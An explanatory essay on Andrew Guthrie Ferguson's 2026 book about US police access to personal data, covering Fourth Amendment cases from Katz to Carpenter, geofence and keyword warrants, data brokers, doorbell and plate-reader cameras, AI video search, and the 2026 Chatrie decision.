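# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's Your Data Will Be Used Against You (2026): Police Access to Personal Data

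## The book, its author and the law it starts from

*Your Data Will Be Used Against You* is a book by Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, about how police and prosecutors in the United States get personal data and use it as evidence. NYU Press published it on 17 March 2026, with the subtitle *Policing in the Age of Self-Surveillance*. It has 311 pages, about fifty of them references, but Ferguson is writing for general readers as much as for other lawyers.

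"In a world where everything is data, everything is evidence," Ferguson writes in the introduction, which the Social Science Research Council ran the month before as *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* (2026). A map app can only give directions if it follows the phone, and a smartwatch can only count heartbeats if it records them. Once the record exists, a detective can ask for it. People are therefore "at best" a warrant away from exposure, a warrant being a judge's or magistrate's written permission for a search. Police can get some of this data without a warrant, and where they do need one, Ferguson thinks they get it too easily. On *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he said he was most struck, while researching the book, that no data is too private for police to obtain with a warrant.

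Ferguson opens with an invented example in which two university students live in a state that has criminalized abortion and decide to get one elsewhere. One of them types "Abortion services?" into Google. The car's navigation system logs the drive across the state line, cell-tower records show how long they stayed at the clinic, and toll records, street cameras and licence plate readers show parts of the route. Before *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that legalized abortion nationwide until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, a woman could end a pregnancy and leave almost no such records. An officer could have followed her, but would have had to know which day to start. Ferguson extends the worry to journalists, whistleblowers, gun owners and protesters, since what counts as a crime can change depending on who holds power.

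Ferguson objects that Americans have built recording devices without making rules to go with them. He does not ask anyone to give up their phone. Much of the book consists of cases in which police used data to catch people who had done terrible things, and he says plainly that police should be able to solve such crimes.

The book has three parts. The first has six chapters, on data from homes, things, bodies, cities, papers and likes. The second has three chapters on consequences, which Ferguson titles the power problem, the privacy problem and the "praxis" problem (how the data goes wrong in practice, through error, bias and misuse). The third has three chapters, which propose responses by judges, legislatures and individuals. A short conclusion sets out the "tyrant test", Ferguson's rule that people should design surveillance technology and its legal limits assuming that an abusive ruler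 will control the technology.

### From big data policing to self-surveillance

Ferguson came to the subject from criminal defence. According to his profile at George Washington University's law school, he clerked for a federal appeals judge, taught for two years in a criminal justice clinic at Georgetown, and then spent seven years as a public defender in Washington, DC, handling cases as serious as homicide. He has since written more than 35 law review articles and book chapters and advised the American Law Institute, a body of senior lawyers and judges, on its principles for policing. He also co-wrote the law professors' brief supporting Timothy Carpenter, whose 2018 Supreme Court case set the modern rule on phone location records, according to American University Washington College of Law's *Andrew Guthrie Ferguson*, a profile from an earlier teaching post.

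The new book grows out of *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017), which won a publishers' award for legal studies. Big data policing means the use of large data sets, sensors and algorithms to predict crime, watch places and identify people. Ferguson organized the earlier book around how these tools would change whom police focus on, and where, when and how they work. Departments were buying the tools after a run of police shootings and federal investigations, while their budgets were shrinking, and many hoped that software would look neutral on race. Ferguson warned that it might not be neutral, because records of past policing carry past bias into the predictions, and officers and judges can rarely see how the system made them. He called this "black data". He also saw some promise in using data to help supervisors monitor police and to point cities to the social causes of crime.

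Predictive policing, the technology that drew most attention at the time, comes in two forms. Place-based systems use an algorithm to predict where crime will happen, so that police can send a patrol car there. Ferguson told Carroll that some of this is common sense, since robbers know that drunk people with cash leave bars at one in the morning. Person-based systems score individuals by their criminal records and contacts with police. Gizmodo, covering the first book in 2017, mentioned Chicago's use of disease modelling to predict gun violence. Nine years later, Ferguson says that the person-based experiments in Chicago and Los Angeles "didn't work", in theory or in practice, and that cities have shut down most early systems of both kinds. He said this on a podcast and gave no figures, but it is notable because he had earlier warned that the technology might be powerful. He expects predictive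 policing to return with AI in the next few years, whether or not it works, because a promise to get ahead of crime is easy to sell.

The tools for watching and searching did much better. In an interview with the legal journalist Lee Rawles (2026), Ferguson listed those that had spread since 2017: street cameras with AI-searchable footage, street-corner sensors, and automated plate readers whose records police can link to other databases. Around 300 jurisdictions now have a real-time crime center, a police command room that brings such feeds together. Body cameras also spread, but they disappointed him. Reformers wanted them as a check on officers, but police departments kept control of the footage, and the cameras became another way to watch the public.

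Ferguson's 2017 book mostly left out the public's own part in surveillance. It was about how government was surveilling people, he told Rawles, "and then I realized actually we're part of the problem". He uses the term "self-surveillance" for the tracking that people bring on themselves, either by buying smart devices or by paying taxes that fund public cameras and sensors. In GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* (2026), he calls the tax-funded kind "democratic self-surveillance". He likes to imagine an official at the door who asks to install a wiretap and a camera, and to have a list of what the household reads and buys. Most people would be outraged, although many of them already give all of this to Amazon.

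The term "self-surveillance" fits a doorbell camera better than a street camera. A resident who opposed the cameras on her block has not surveilled herself in any ordinary sense, and Ferguson himself says that people in poor neighbourhoods and communities of colour might answer that none of this is new to them. Even people who buy a device or service have little choice. Each year Ferguson asks his students whether they would give up phone maps after learning that police can get the records, and none of them would. He wouldn't either, because he could not find his children's soccer games without Google Maps. Customers also cannot negotiate with Amazon over what happens to their data. So although the word "self" seems to blame the buyer, Ferguson looks mainly to courts and legislatures for a remedy.

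### The Fourth Amendment cases

The main constitutional limit on police access to data is the Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Most of the disputes are about what counts as a "search". Legally, a search is a government act that intrudes on a protected interest, such as a reasonable expectation of privacy. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability, which may be less than an even chance, that they will find the evidence. The warrant must also describe what they may search and seize. If what police do is not a search, the amendment does not apply, and they can do it without a judge's approval or any stated reason unless a statute says otherwise.

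Courts once decided what was a search mainly by asking whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. That changed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). Charles Katz had phoned in betting information from a public booth in Los Angeles, and FBI agents recorded him with a device on the outside of the booth. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the test that grew out of the case, the amendment protects what a person seeks to keep private if society is prepared to accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable. No fixed formula determines which expectations are reasonable. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court's latest decision in this line, the majority relied on historical "guideposts", chiefly the founders' fear of arbitrary power and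 a later warning against "a too permeating police surveillance".

Two cases from the 1970s then removed Fourth Amendment protection from a great deal of information. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators got a bootlegger's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a phone company recorded, at the request of police, the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Court held that neither man could object, because each had voluntarily given the information to a business and taken the risk that the business would pass it on. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information handed to a company or another person. The doctrine affected only a few kinds of record in 1979, but nearly every smart device now sends its data to a company's servers, so on a literal reading it would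 cover most of the data in Ferguson's first six chapters.

Tracking people in public was a separate problem. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court found no search because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices found a search, but they split over the reason. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term tracking itself invaded privacy, because before GPS no police force could have afforded to log a car's every movement for weeks. The second reason mattered more, since it also covers tracking that involves no trespass.

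*Riley v. California* (2014) concerned police searches of the phone itself. Officers can normally search what a person is carrying when arrested, such as a wallet or handbag, without a warrant. San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and arrested him over guns in the car. They then searched his phone and found material that tied him to a gang and an earlier shooting. The Supreme Court ruled that they had needed a warrant because a phone holds so much personal information. Ferguson thinks the case could easily have gone the other way.

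The case closest to the book's concerns is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a string of robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Michigan and Ohio. Whenever a phone connects to a cell tower, the carrier gets a time-stamped record. The FBI obtained 127 days of these records from MetroPCS and two days from Sprint, for a total of 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. Agents had court orders, but the statute behind them required only grounds to think the records were relevant and material to an investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search and that police generally need a warrant for them.

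The majority had to deal with the third-party doctrine to reach that result, because the carriers held the data. Chief Justice John Roberts gave two reasons for not applying it. Location records reveal far more than bank slips or dialled numbers do, and nobody really chooses to share them, because modern life requires a phone and a phone makes the records automatically. The Intercept's *Supreme Court Rules That Government Must Get a Warrant* (2018) quoted Roberts as writing that the fact that a third party gathers the information "does not make it any less deserving of Fourth Amendment protection". *Miller* and *Smith* remained good law.

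Ferguson likes to say that the law is still "analog". He told Carroll that he had taught it the same way for sixteen years, and that he has to explain payphones and microfiche to students who have never seen either. He overstates this a little, since the Supreme Court decided *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* during those years, though it decided each of them narrowly.

### What *Carpenter* left open

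The first gap concerned time. In *Carpenter*, the Court said that seven days of location records, the period requested from one carrier, was enough to make a search. The 127 days for which the case is usually cited is the span of records that the other carrier produced. The Court declined to decide whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without triggering the Fourth Amendment. A day's or an hour's worth of movements was therefore open to argument, although a single hour can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

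The other gap concerned who holds the data. *Carpenter* dealt with phone carriers, which create records whenever a phone is on. Users had to switch on Google's location log, so the government could argue that they had volunteered the information, as Miller had with his bank. A Virginia case involved both gaps, with only two hours of data and Google as the holder, and the federal appeals court there split seven to seven on whether a search had taken place. The question was still unsettled when Ferguson's book came out. Three months later, the Supreme Court ruled in the same case, *Chatrie*, that it was a search.

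The old doctrine still has force for data other than location. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, a ruling that the lawyer William Fallon cites to show how aggressively some courts still apply the doctrine. Police need a warrant to enter a home, but Ferguson calls it "an open question" whether they need one to get video from a living-room camera when they request it from Amazon or Google. *Riley* does not settle the question, because it protected data on the phone a suspect was carrying, and copies of the same photographs or messages may also be on a company's server.

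## How data from phones, cars, homes and bodies reaches the police

A company that keeps its customers' records on its own servers can search all of them at once, so police can start without a suspect. They name a place and a time, and the company tells them who was there. The usual tool is a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report which phones were inside a given area during a given time. Google got its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. By 2022 they made up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, according to Lauck (2022), the trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Chatrie*. The judge heard two Google employees testify and described in detail how one of these warrants worked.

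### The Chatrie robbery

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras filmed him walking in with what looked like a phone at his ear. One woman told police that the robber was her ex-boyfriend, and a bank employee pointed them to a man who drove a blue Buick and, like the robber, wore a traffic vest. The detective ruled out both men. On 14 June, with no leads left, he got a magistrate to sign a geofence warrant addressed to Google.

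Google could answer it because of Location History, a feature that let users look back at where they had been. It was off by default, but Google prompted people to turn it on when they set up an account and again when they first opened apps such as Maps or Photos. About a third of active users turned it on. Once it was on, Google logged the phone's position about every two minutes, even when the phone was not in use, and stored it in a database called the Sensorvault. To find the phones in one small circle, Google had to check the records of every user in the database.

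Early geofence warrants demanded the identity of everyone in an area. In 2018, after talks with the Justice Department, Google adopted a three-step procedure. First, it would list the phones inside the area by code number, with times and coordinates. The detective drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres, which took in the credit union and a church next door, asked for the hour around the robbery, and got data on 19 phones. Second, the police would pick out the phones that looked relevant, and Google would send more of their movements, still without names. The detective picked nine and got two hours of data on each, wherever the phone had been. Third, the police would choose again, and Google would identify the users. The detective chose three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after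 it.

Ferguson writes that police narrowed the 19 phones to three and then to one, but according to the court record they narrowed them to nine and then to three. Google therefore identified two other people along with Chatrie, and police had to investigate further to settle on him.

The detective had to show probable cause only once, to the magistrate. No judge reviewed his choice of nine phones or his choice of three. He had first asked Google for the names and extra movements of all 19 users, but a Google employee objected that the warrant required him to narrow the list. Google had no firm rule about how far he had to narrow it. After he got the three names, he asked for more information about one of the accounts, and Google said it would produce nothing further under this warrant.

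The location data was also imprecise. Google estimated each position and drew a circle around it, which it expected to contain the phone about 68 percent of the time. The largest circle in this case had a radius of about 387 metres, more than twice that of the geofence. A hotel, a Ruby Tuesday restaurant, a home for the elderly and part of an apartment complex all lay inside that circle, and the phone could have been in any of them. Defence lawyers thought Google had wrongly placed one user, whom they called "Mr. Blue", at the scene. He appeared inside the geofence some seventeen minutes before the robbery and outside it 27 seconds later, apparently driving down a nearby road. Police still received two hours of his movements, including the apartment complex where he began and ended the trip. Code numbers replaced the users' names, but a defence expert testified that he could probably identify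 such users from a few points like these by looking up their homes in tax records and checking social media.

Other warrants covered far more people. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) described one that covered over a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico, and another that covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. Google challenged both and won. It chose its worst examples, so they are weak evidence about the typical warrant. Google had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. In many of those cases, they probably did not need the data very badly. The Supreme Court noted that nobody is sure how often the technique works.

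Google has since stopped answering geofence warrants. In December 2023 it announced that it would keep Location History on users' own devices, and by July 2025 it had moved or deleted everything on its servers. Criminal Legal News reports that the new storage is encrypted and Google cannot open it. Police can still get a warrant for the history on a particular phone, but they need a suspect first. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have received geofence warrants too, although Google is the only company known to have complied. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the law still matters for older cases and for companies that have not changed their practices. Still, Ferguson's best-documented example of police starting from a place rather than a person had mostly ended eight months before his book came out.

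### Searches by keyword

Google did not make the same change to its search records. Marlow and Granick, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, describe reverse keyword warrants, which demand the identity of everyone who searched for a certain word or phrase during a set period. Ferguson's interviewer at The Record had reported on a case in which police found a rape suspect by asking Google who had looked up the victim's address. Ferguson worries more about phrases such as "early signs of pregnancy", an example he gives in GW Today. A search for that phrase could interest an investigator in a state that has banned abortion.

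The leading case is *People v. Seymour* (2023), from Colorado. Someone had set fire to a house in Denver and killed five people. Police had no suspects, so they got a warrant for the accounts used to search for the address in roughly the two weeks before the fire, and the results led them to a teenager named Gavin Seymour. Colorado's supreme court held that the state constitution protects a person's search history, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Pennsylvania's highest court took a much narrower view of privacy in *Kurtz* two years later, so what police had to show to get a list of searches depended partly on the state.

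Few people have an innocent reason to look up a stranger's house just before an arson there, so a short list of accounts that did is strong evidence. A list of accounts that searched for a common phrase would include students, worried parents and novelists. The person who made the search may also be someone else in the account holder's household.

### Cars, heartbeats and step counts

Some of the book's best stories involve a single device whose owner police already suspected, or soon did. Cathy Bernstein drove away from a crash, and her Ford reported it through 911 Assist, a feature that calls emergency services after a collision. Police needed no warrant because the car had called them. Such a call shows that a crash took place and roughly when, but police still have to establish who was driving and who was at fault.

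Most of what a car records goes to companies rather than to the police. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Connected Cars Are a Surveillance Platform*, discusses a study by Northeastern University researchers and *Consumer Reports* that traced data from cars and their apps. Nearly every manufacturer sent some of this data to outside companies, and almost a quarter of the apps sent out information that identifies people, such as the owner's name, the vehicle identification number or a precise location. The recipients included insurers, lenders, thousands of data brokers, and state and local agencies. Those agencies work on planning, traffic and safety, so the study is not evidence that police routinely get car data this way, but it does show how many companies a detective could now approach. Under *Jones*, police need a warrant to attach a tracker to a car. Ferguson says that with a warrant they can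 also get data from the tracking devices already in most modern cars.

Medical devices trouble Ferguson more. Detectives in Ohio suspected a man of burning down his own house for the insurance. He had told them how he escaped the fire. His pacemaker sent readings to his doctor, and the detectives got a warrant for the file in the doctor's office. Ferguson discussed the case with Daniel Solove, a fellow law professor at George Washington, in a conversation published in part by Solove's training company, TeachPrivacy. He said that the heartbeat data disproved the man's account and that the detectives had done nothing wrong, but he would still prefer that police could not get such records, even in a criminal case.

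According to the book's publicity, the man was convicted. Ferguson has told the story in at least three interviews. He says that police used the data against the man in court but does not mention a verdict, so the conviction is best treated as unconfirmed. The data also has to be interpreted with care. A pacemaker can record heart rate, but someone has to judge what rate to expect from a sick man carrying his belongings out of a burning house.

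The same kind of data can help a suspect. Ferguson describes a murder case in which data from a man's Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, cleared him by indicating that he was at home and not moving when someone killed the victim elsewhere. A wristband lying on a bedside table would also record no steps, so an alibi like this is stronger if the device picked up a pulse. But without the Fitbit data, the man might have had only his own word that he was asleep. In his introduction, Ferguson accepts that some readers will take his stories as proof that the technology is "a great gift to criminal justice".

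A suspect can volunteer his own step count as evidence, which is different from the police seeking it against his wishes. A rule that barred all health data from court would have to address alibis that depend on it. One possible answer is to let the owner, but not the prosecution, use the data, much as a defendant can choose whether to testify.

### Buying the data

Police can buy a good deal of location data without a warrant or even a suspected crime. Ferguson explained to Carroll that a flashlight app is free because its maker sells data about the phone. The buyers include data brokers, which collect personal data and resell it, mostly for advertising. A broker's records are usually tied to a phone rather than a named person, but anyone with enough of the phone's movements can often work out who carries it. The defence expert in the Chatrie case explained how to do this with a much smaller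 set of location points.

Federal agencies are among the customers. On the day Ferguson spoke to Carroll in March 2026, the news included a report that the Department of Homeland Security was using advertising data to track people for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the department's agencies, has added 24 AI applications, some of which review social media and mobile device data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology*. The mobile device data could also come from phones that agents have seized, so the agency may not buy everything it analyses.

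Ferguson calls these purchases a "work around". *Carpenter* requires a warrant when police make a phone company hand over location records, but brokers sell them willingly, and Congress has not passed a bill that would ban the practice. He says this makes much of the struggle over the Fourth Amendment "feel hollow". He has a point, since a department that cannot show a judge probable cause may be able to buy similar data.

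Data purchases are harder to study than warrants. Google could count the geofence warrants it received, and Chatrie's lawyers could question its employees under oath about how accurate the positions were. A sale produces no affidavit for a defence lawyer to challenge. If police use the purchased data only as a tip and then collect other evidence, the defendant may never find out about it. Mistakes are also likely, because the buyer often has to guess who owns a phone from where it is overnight, and several people may sleep there.

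### Doorbells, licence plates and live video

Many people give police their data voluntarily. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, has built part of its business on this sharing. Ferguson writes that more than 2,350 police departments have partnered with Ring to encourage people to share video. Police don't need a warrant for footage the owner agrees to share, and if the owner refuses, they can seek it from Amazon.

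Home video can be decisive evidence. In one of the book's cases, a man's Google Nest camera recorded him killing his wife. But doorbell cameras rarely record crimes. Ferguson estimates that 99.9 percent of the time they record their owners, or neighbours who never agreed to be recorded. If a woman leaves her house with a protest sign, the camera across the street may film her, and the neighbour who owns it decides whether police see the footage.

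Ring owners can now also connect a camera directly to the local real-time crime center. The owner consents once, in advance, and police can then bring up the camera with a click, without asking for a particular clip.

The public has pushed back at least once. In 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for technology that could find lost dogs, and many viewers concluded that it could find people just as easily. After the backlash, Ring ended a partnership with Flock Safety, which sells automated licence plate readers, and Ferguson says Ring has "essentially walked away" from the dog-finding product. These changes did not extend to the direct links to crime centers.

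Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and a police department can search for a car in the records of departments in other states. The company's software now also looks for travel patterns that it classes as suspicious and alerts police to them. Ferguson says police have sometimes responded to these alerts by stopping the car on a pretext, such as speeding, and then investigating the driver. What counts as suspicious is "an open question". A driver who makes the same long trip every week may be a drug courier or a woman visiting her father in a nursing home.

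A crime center can combine license plate records with video from street cameras, body cameras, drones and private businesses. When someone calls 911, an analyst can click on the nearest camera, send a drone, and look up past crimes at the address before officers arrive. Ferguson thinks police will find this too helpful to give up, because officers know more about the danger they are walking into and the cameras record witnesses who may leave before police arrive.

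Ferguson worries most about AI that can search the video. The software labels everything in view, even a door left ajar. If a bank robber wore a blue sweater, an analyst can search for every blue sweater in the city, pick out the one near the bank, and follow it from camera to camera, including backwards through the recordings. Until recently, cities had too few people to watch all the video they could record, which protected privacy almost by accident. Police do not need a judge's approval to run such a search. Ferguson says that no federal law covers it and that there is otherwise "no real law on it."

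When Carroll asked whether this was hypothetical, Ferguson pointed to the 300 or so jurisdictions with crime centers, but he did not say how many can run the blue-sweater search on all their cameras. It seems safer to say that crime centers are common and that the most powerful software is spreading among them.

The software also tracks the robber by his sweater. If he takes it off in an alley and someone in a similar one walks out the other end, the trail may lead to the wrong person. Other cameras may well have recorded what happened, and that footage could clear an innocent suspect, as the Fitbit data did. But cities have not settled how long police must keep the footage, or what they must do when it helps the defence. Ferguson raises the same problem about drones, which even small departments now send to emergency calls.

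## Why Ferguson finds warrants weak, and what he asks of judges

When the Supreme Court decides that police have taken a new technology too far, it usually tells them to get a warrant, as it did in *Riley* and *Carpenter*. Ferguson thinks this remedy limits police much less than it seems to, and in the book's introduction describes warrants as "keys to access information, rather than barriers to prevent access".

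### The case against relying on warrants

Ferguson starts with the standard of proof, probable cause, which he puts "in the 30s" as a percentage. The U.S. Supreme Court has never given it a number, and in *Chatrie* it repeated its older warning that nobody can usefully reduce probable cause to "a neat set of legal rules". Ferguson's figure is best read as an experienced lawyer's estimate of what the term means in practice.

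A low standard for warrants matters more for data than for houses. A detective who wants to search a garage for a stolen bicycle needs some reason to think the bicycle is there. But most people carry a phone that records where they go, so once police have a suspect, a relevant record almost certainly exists. In *Digital Rummaging*, the law review article that sets out his constitutional theory, Ferguson (2024) quotes Chief Justice Roberts making a similar point in *Riley*. Roberts wrote that only a "particularly inexperienced or unimaginative" officer could fail to come up with reasons to expect evidence of just about any crime on a phone. He was rejecting a looser rule for searches at arrest, but his remark also suggests that a warrant for a phone will not be hard to get.

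Magistrates also normally get all their facts from the police, and nobody speaks for the suspect or for the other people whose records the warrant will take in. Some magistrates are not lawyers. Ferguson told The Record that the one who signed the Chatrie warrant had just graduated from college and finished his training for the job, and had not been to law school.

Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), courts generally admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant, even if the magistrate should not have issued it. The exceptions are narrow, such as when officers knew the affidavit was false or the magistrate approved the application without scrutinizing it. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still let prosecutors use the data.

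Ferguson also objects that a warrant can reach anything, however private. He cites research that found more than a dozen decisions, over about a century, treating a person's private papers as exempt from seizure even under a valid warrant. Courts have since abandoned that rule, and no similar rule protects a diary on a phone or the readings from a pacemaker.

Finally, legislatures decide what counts as a crime, and so what police can get a warrant for. This is why Ferguson opens with the two students who leave their state for an abortion. A detective who heard about the trip would need to show a fair probability that Google and the phone company hold evidence of the offence, and they almost certainly do. Even a magistrate with a law degree and twenty years' experience would have to approve the application, because nothing is wrong with it. Ferguson writes that everyone who helped the woman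 or communicated with her about the abortion, which would include the mother she texted, becomes a possible accomplice, whose own records police can then seek. Investigators could also begin before they had heard of the couple, by asking who had searched for abortion services or whose phone had been at the clinic.

Ferguson says the couple "will be convicted", which is too confident. Lawyers dispute whether a state can punish an abortion that was legal where it took place, and Ferguson says that money and privilege still protect couples like this one from prosecution. But the evidence would be available to any prosecutor who wanted to bring a case.

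Ferguson also uses the example to answer people who say they have nothing to hide. Whether they do depends partly on what laws the legislature passes next. Some of the American founders were smugglers and tax evaders, and later generations prosecuted abolitionists, draft avoiders and religious dissenters. Ferguson notes that all of them would have been far easier to convict with today's records. The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, so a new abortion ban could not make last year's clinic visit a crime. But police could still use old records to decide whom to watch, and an official can use them to embarrass or intimidate someone without bringing charges.

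Criminalization is the most alarming part of Ferguson's argument, but it is a stronger objection to the criminal law than to warrants. If an abortion ban is unjust, convicting someone under it is unjust even when the evidence is a neighbour's testimony. A stricter standard of proof would not protect the couple, because the case against them would meet a 90 percent threshold as easily as one in the 30s. The data makes a bad law easy to enforce. That is a serious harm, since people have often escaped such laws only because nobody could prove anything, but better warrants would not prevent it.

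The low standard, the one-sided application and the untrained magistrate are faults in warrants themselves. Even when the law is just, they let police search people on weak evidence. States could reduce these faults, for example by requiring magistrates to be lawyers. Ferguson's complaint that no data is too private for a warrant to reach applies whether or not the law is just. A rule that put some records out of reach would protect the couple, but also a murderer.

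### Informational security

Ferguson wants judges to rethink what the Fourth Amendment protects in "persons, houses, papers, and effects". He argues that it protects them largely for the information they hold. People care about a home because of what happens inside it. A search of colonial household goods could reveal a family's religion, so a religious icon mattered more than a cast-iron pot. Officers who seized papers wanted to know what they said, and courts already apply the protection of "persons" to blood, urine and DNA.

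He calls this interest "informational security", which he defined in an earlier article as personal information "secured in some manner from governmental intrusion". On this reasoning, heartbeat data counts as part of the person and a thermostat's log as part of the house, even when a company stores both. Police could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by getting the data from the company, as the third-party doctrine often lets them do.

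The words "in some manner" are vague. A password presumably secures a file, but if a doorbell camera films a neighbour on the pavement, it is less clear what secures her image, because she never controlled the recording. The idea works best for data about a device's owner, but many of Ferguson's worries are about other people.

### The rummaging test

His other proposal concerns how police get information. In the eighteenth century, British officials used general warrants and writs of assistance to search homes without naming a particular person, place or item. In two English cases that influenced the founders, *Wilkes v. Wood* and *Entick v. Carrington*, officers had searched private papers for seditious writing. The Fourth Amendment was largely a response to such searches, which judges still call "rummaging".

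Ferguson shows that the word "rummaging" recurs in Supreme Court cases about how far a search may go. Police who impound a car, for example, may list its contents but may not use the inventory as a pretext to search generally for evidence. The Court gave rummaging less attention when it asked whether a search had taken place at all. Ferguson thinks this is because police could not rummage with older devices. The beeper in *Knotts* worked only if officers stayed close to the car. The Court did worry when police could collect a great deal. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), it struck down a law that allowed police to bug offices for months, and compared the practice to a general warrant.

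Under the rummaging test, a judge would ask whether police are seeking protected information "in an unparticularized or overbroad manner". If they are, they have conducted a search, and an unreasonable one. The test would sit beside the existing tests for trespass and expectations of privacy. Four questions help the judge to decide:

- Is the power arbitrary, so that police can use it against anyone without a particular reason?
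- Does the search overreach, spreading to crimes or people outside its original justification?
- Does it intrude on a protected interest, such as the body, the home, private papers or a long record of someone's movements?
- Does it expose private details that officials could use to control or shame people?

A power to rummage can fail the test even if police never use it, because people are less secure when they know officials could search them at will. A search can also fail the test even with a warrant.

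In one smart-home case, New Hampshire police wanted Amazon to turn over what an Alexa speaker might have recorded of a double killing. A request for a few hours of audio from the scene has a clear justification and a limit, but a request made on a hunch for months of speaker, lighting and refrigerator logs has neither. Most of what police got from the broader request would be "innocent, embarrassing, or irrelevant", as Natalie Ram quotes Ferguson in her 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Judges can use the test to distinguish these requests without deciding how much privacy people expect in their refrigerator data.

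Long-term pole cameras are a harder case. In *United States v. Tuggle*, federal agents who suspected a man of dealing methamphetamine put up three cameras around his home without a warrant and watched it for eighteen months. A federal appeals court found no violation, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2022, as Khabbaz recounts in the *Yale Law Journal*. The usual reasoning is that anyone on the street could have seen the same things. Ferguson calls such filming a form of rummaging into a person's life. The agents did have a suspect, so the charge of arbitrariness is weaker here than it would be against a plate reader that photographs every car. The better objection is overreach, since the cameras also recorded visitors and innocent errands. Ferguson thinks police might lawfully use both pole cameras and smart-home data under a careful warrant, with time limits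 and rules that minimize what they collect.

He is less sure about geofence requests, the subject of *Everything-Everywhere Searches* (2025). He describes such mass searches as pervasive, digital and indiscriminate. They cover nearly everyone, and police can use them to look back in time. Ferguson sees "rhetorical parallels" between geofence warrants and general warrants even when a magistrate has approved the request, and he thinks that much stricter limits might only "slightly alleviate" the problem. "Rhetorical" is apt, because a colonial officer with a general warrant searched a family's cupboards, whereas the detective in the Chatrie case at first saw coded coordinates for 19 phones. The comparison is closest for Google's search of the whole database, which no police officer saw.

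Ram's review of both articles is admiring, partly because Jotwell asks scholars to write about work they like. She thinks the history may appeal especially to originalists, who interpret the Constitution by what it meant when it was adopted. She also singles out Ferguson's most controversial suggestion, that some surveillance may be so invasive that no warrant should permit it. Ferguson has not drawn a firm line between searches that need a better warrant and searches that no warrant could justify, and a judge would need that line.

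In a rival theory, Orin Kerr (2025), a law professor at Stanford, argues that both of the Court's existing tests depend on intrusion, and that *Katz* remains important when judges read it this way. Kerr was not answering Ferguson, who cites Kerr's earlier historical work to support his own account. But if Kerr is right, courts have less need for a third test. They could use intrusion to decide whether police had conducted a search, and deal with arbitrariness and overreach when deciding whether the search was reasonable.

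The history does not fully support Ferguson either. He quotes Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Carpenter*, which also condemns rummaging. But Alito argued that general warrants were hateful because officers got evidence by going through people's private rooms and papers. No officer does that when a company looks up its own records and sends police a list. Ferguson can answer that the list may reveal more than those searches did, but he then has to rely on informational security rather than on the colonial practice.

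His test also depends on the doctrine it is supposed to supplement. A judge must already know which interests the Constitution protects before asking whether police intruded on one, and Ferguson includes long-term location on his list because of *Jones* and *Carpenter*. He concedes that his definition of rummaging is "admittedly broad" and that the idea cannot clear up all the confusion. It seems more useful for explaining what is wrong with mass searches than for making close cases easy.

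### *Chatrie v. United States*

In *Chatrie*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they get a phone's location history from a company, even if they take only two hours of it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

The government's main argument was that two hours revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment makes no exception for short searches. An officer who opens a front door just far enough to see the rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* totaled only 18 minutes. She also thought the two-hour request did little to limit police, because they could pick those hours from a record of everything the user had done. At oral argument, the government conceded that following someone into a home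 for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that police cannot know in advance what they will find, so the legality of a search cannot depend on what they find.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had volunteered his movements to Google because he had turned on Location History, which most users had not. Kagan answered in part by pointing to how Google had obtained his consent. Google warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature, but its prompts did not mention how often it would log their position or that the government might get the records.

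The rest of her answer applied well beyond Google's prompts. She wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photograph, requires them to turn something on, and that they still regard the results as their own. In her view, they do not share private information with a company, in the sense that would let police have it freely, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". This reasoning would help Ferguson with most smart devices, since their owners also have to set them up and accept terms. But the holding covers only location, and *Miller*, the bank records case, is still good law.

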